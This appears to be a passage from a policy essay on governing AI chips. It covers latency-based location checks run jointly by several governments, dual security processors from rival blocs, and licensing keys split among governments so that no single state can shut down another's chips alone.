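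Some buyers will therefore pay for independence from the United States. Wang (2026) reports in *Rebellions targets 100-plus NPU racks as UK steps up chip spending* that Rebellions is trying to place more than 100 racks of its chips in Britain, which could give it a way into Europe's market for "sovereign" computing. It could advertise to such customers that its chips aren't tracked. For now, supply is too limited for this to matter much. If foreign designers' sales grew large enough, American vendors could ask Commerce to use the Chip Security Act's competitiveness waiver, so it would be wise to bind those designers early.

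#### Sharing control of location checks

Several governments could run the servers together, so that no single one held all the records or decided every result. The arrangement would also have to prevent each government from protecting its own smugglers. Suppose a chip is registered in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the only server that can rule out its being in China is in Singapore. A dishonest operator there could falsely report a quick reply from the chip, which would then pass the location check wherever it was.

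A second server in Jakarta would prevent this. Jakarta is about 2,700 kilometers from Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, so a reply within 25 milliseconds rules out China. Johor is close enough to meet that limit under ordinary conditions. If the chip had to pass both checks, officials in Singapore and Indonesia would both have to lie to hide it. Requiring both checks would also cause more false alarms, since a fault on either route would make a chip that really is in Johor fail.

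Open designs would help with the fear of hidden functions. A device with two security processors from rival blocs would also help, and Aarne and Petrie think third countries could trust it too, as long as the blocs don't collude. They suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. They also suggest that each bloc build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them hard to open. They reject that exchange for the processor itself, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

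#### Sharing control of licenses

Licensing gives allies more to lose, because whoever signs the licenses can shut down the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. Wassenaar is a poor model for running a licensing system. It has no inspectors, each member decides how to apply the agreed lists, and Russia can block changes because decisions need consensus. The IAEA is closer to what licensing would need because it has its own staff and equipment.

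Governments could also divide the power to sign licenses. Suppose five governments each held part of the signing key, and a license needed any three parts. The United States could then shut down South Korea's chips only if two other governments also refused to renew the licenses. It would need the same support to stop a training run it considered dangerous. Requiring all five parts would let the United States act alone, but it would give each of the other four governments the same power over American chips.
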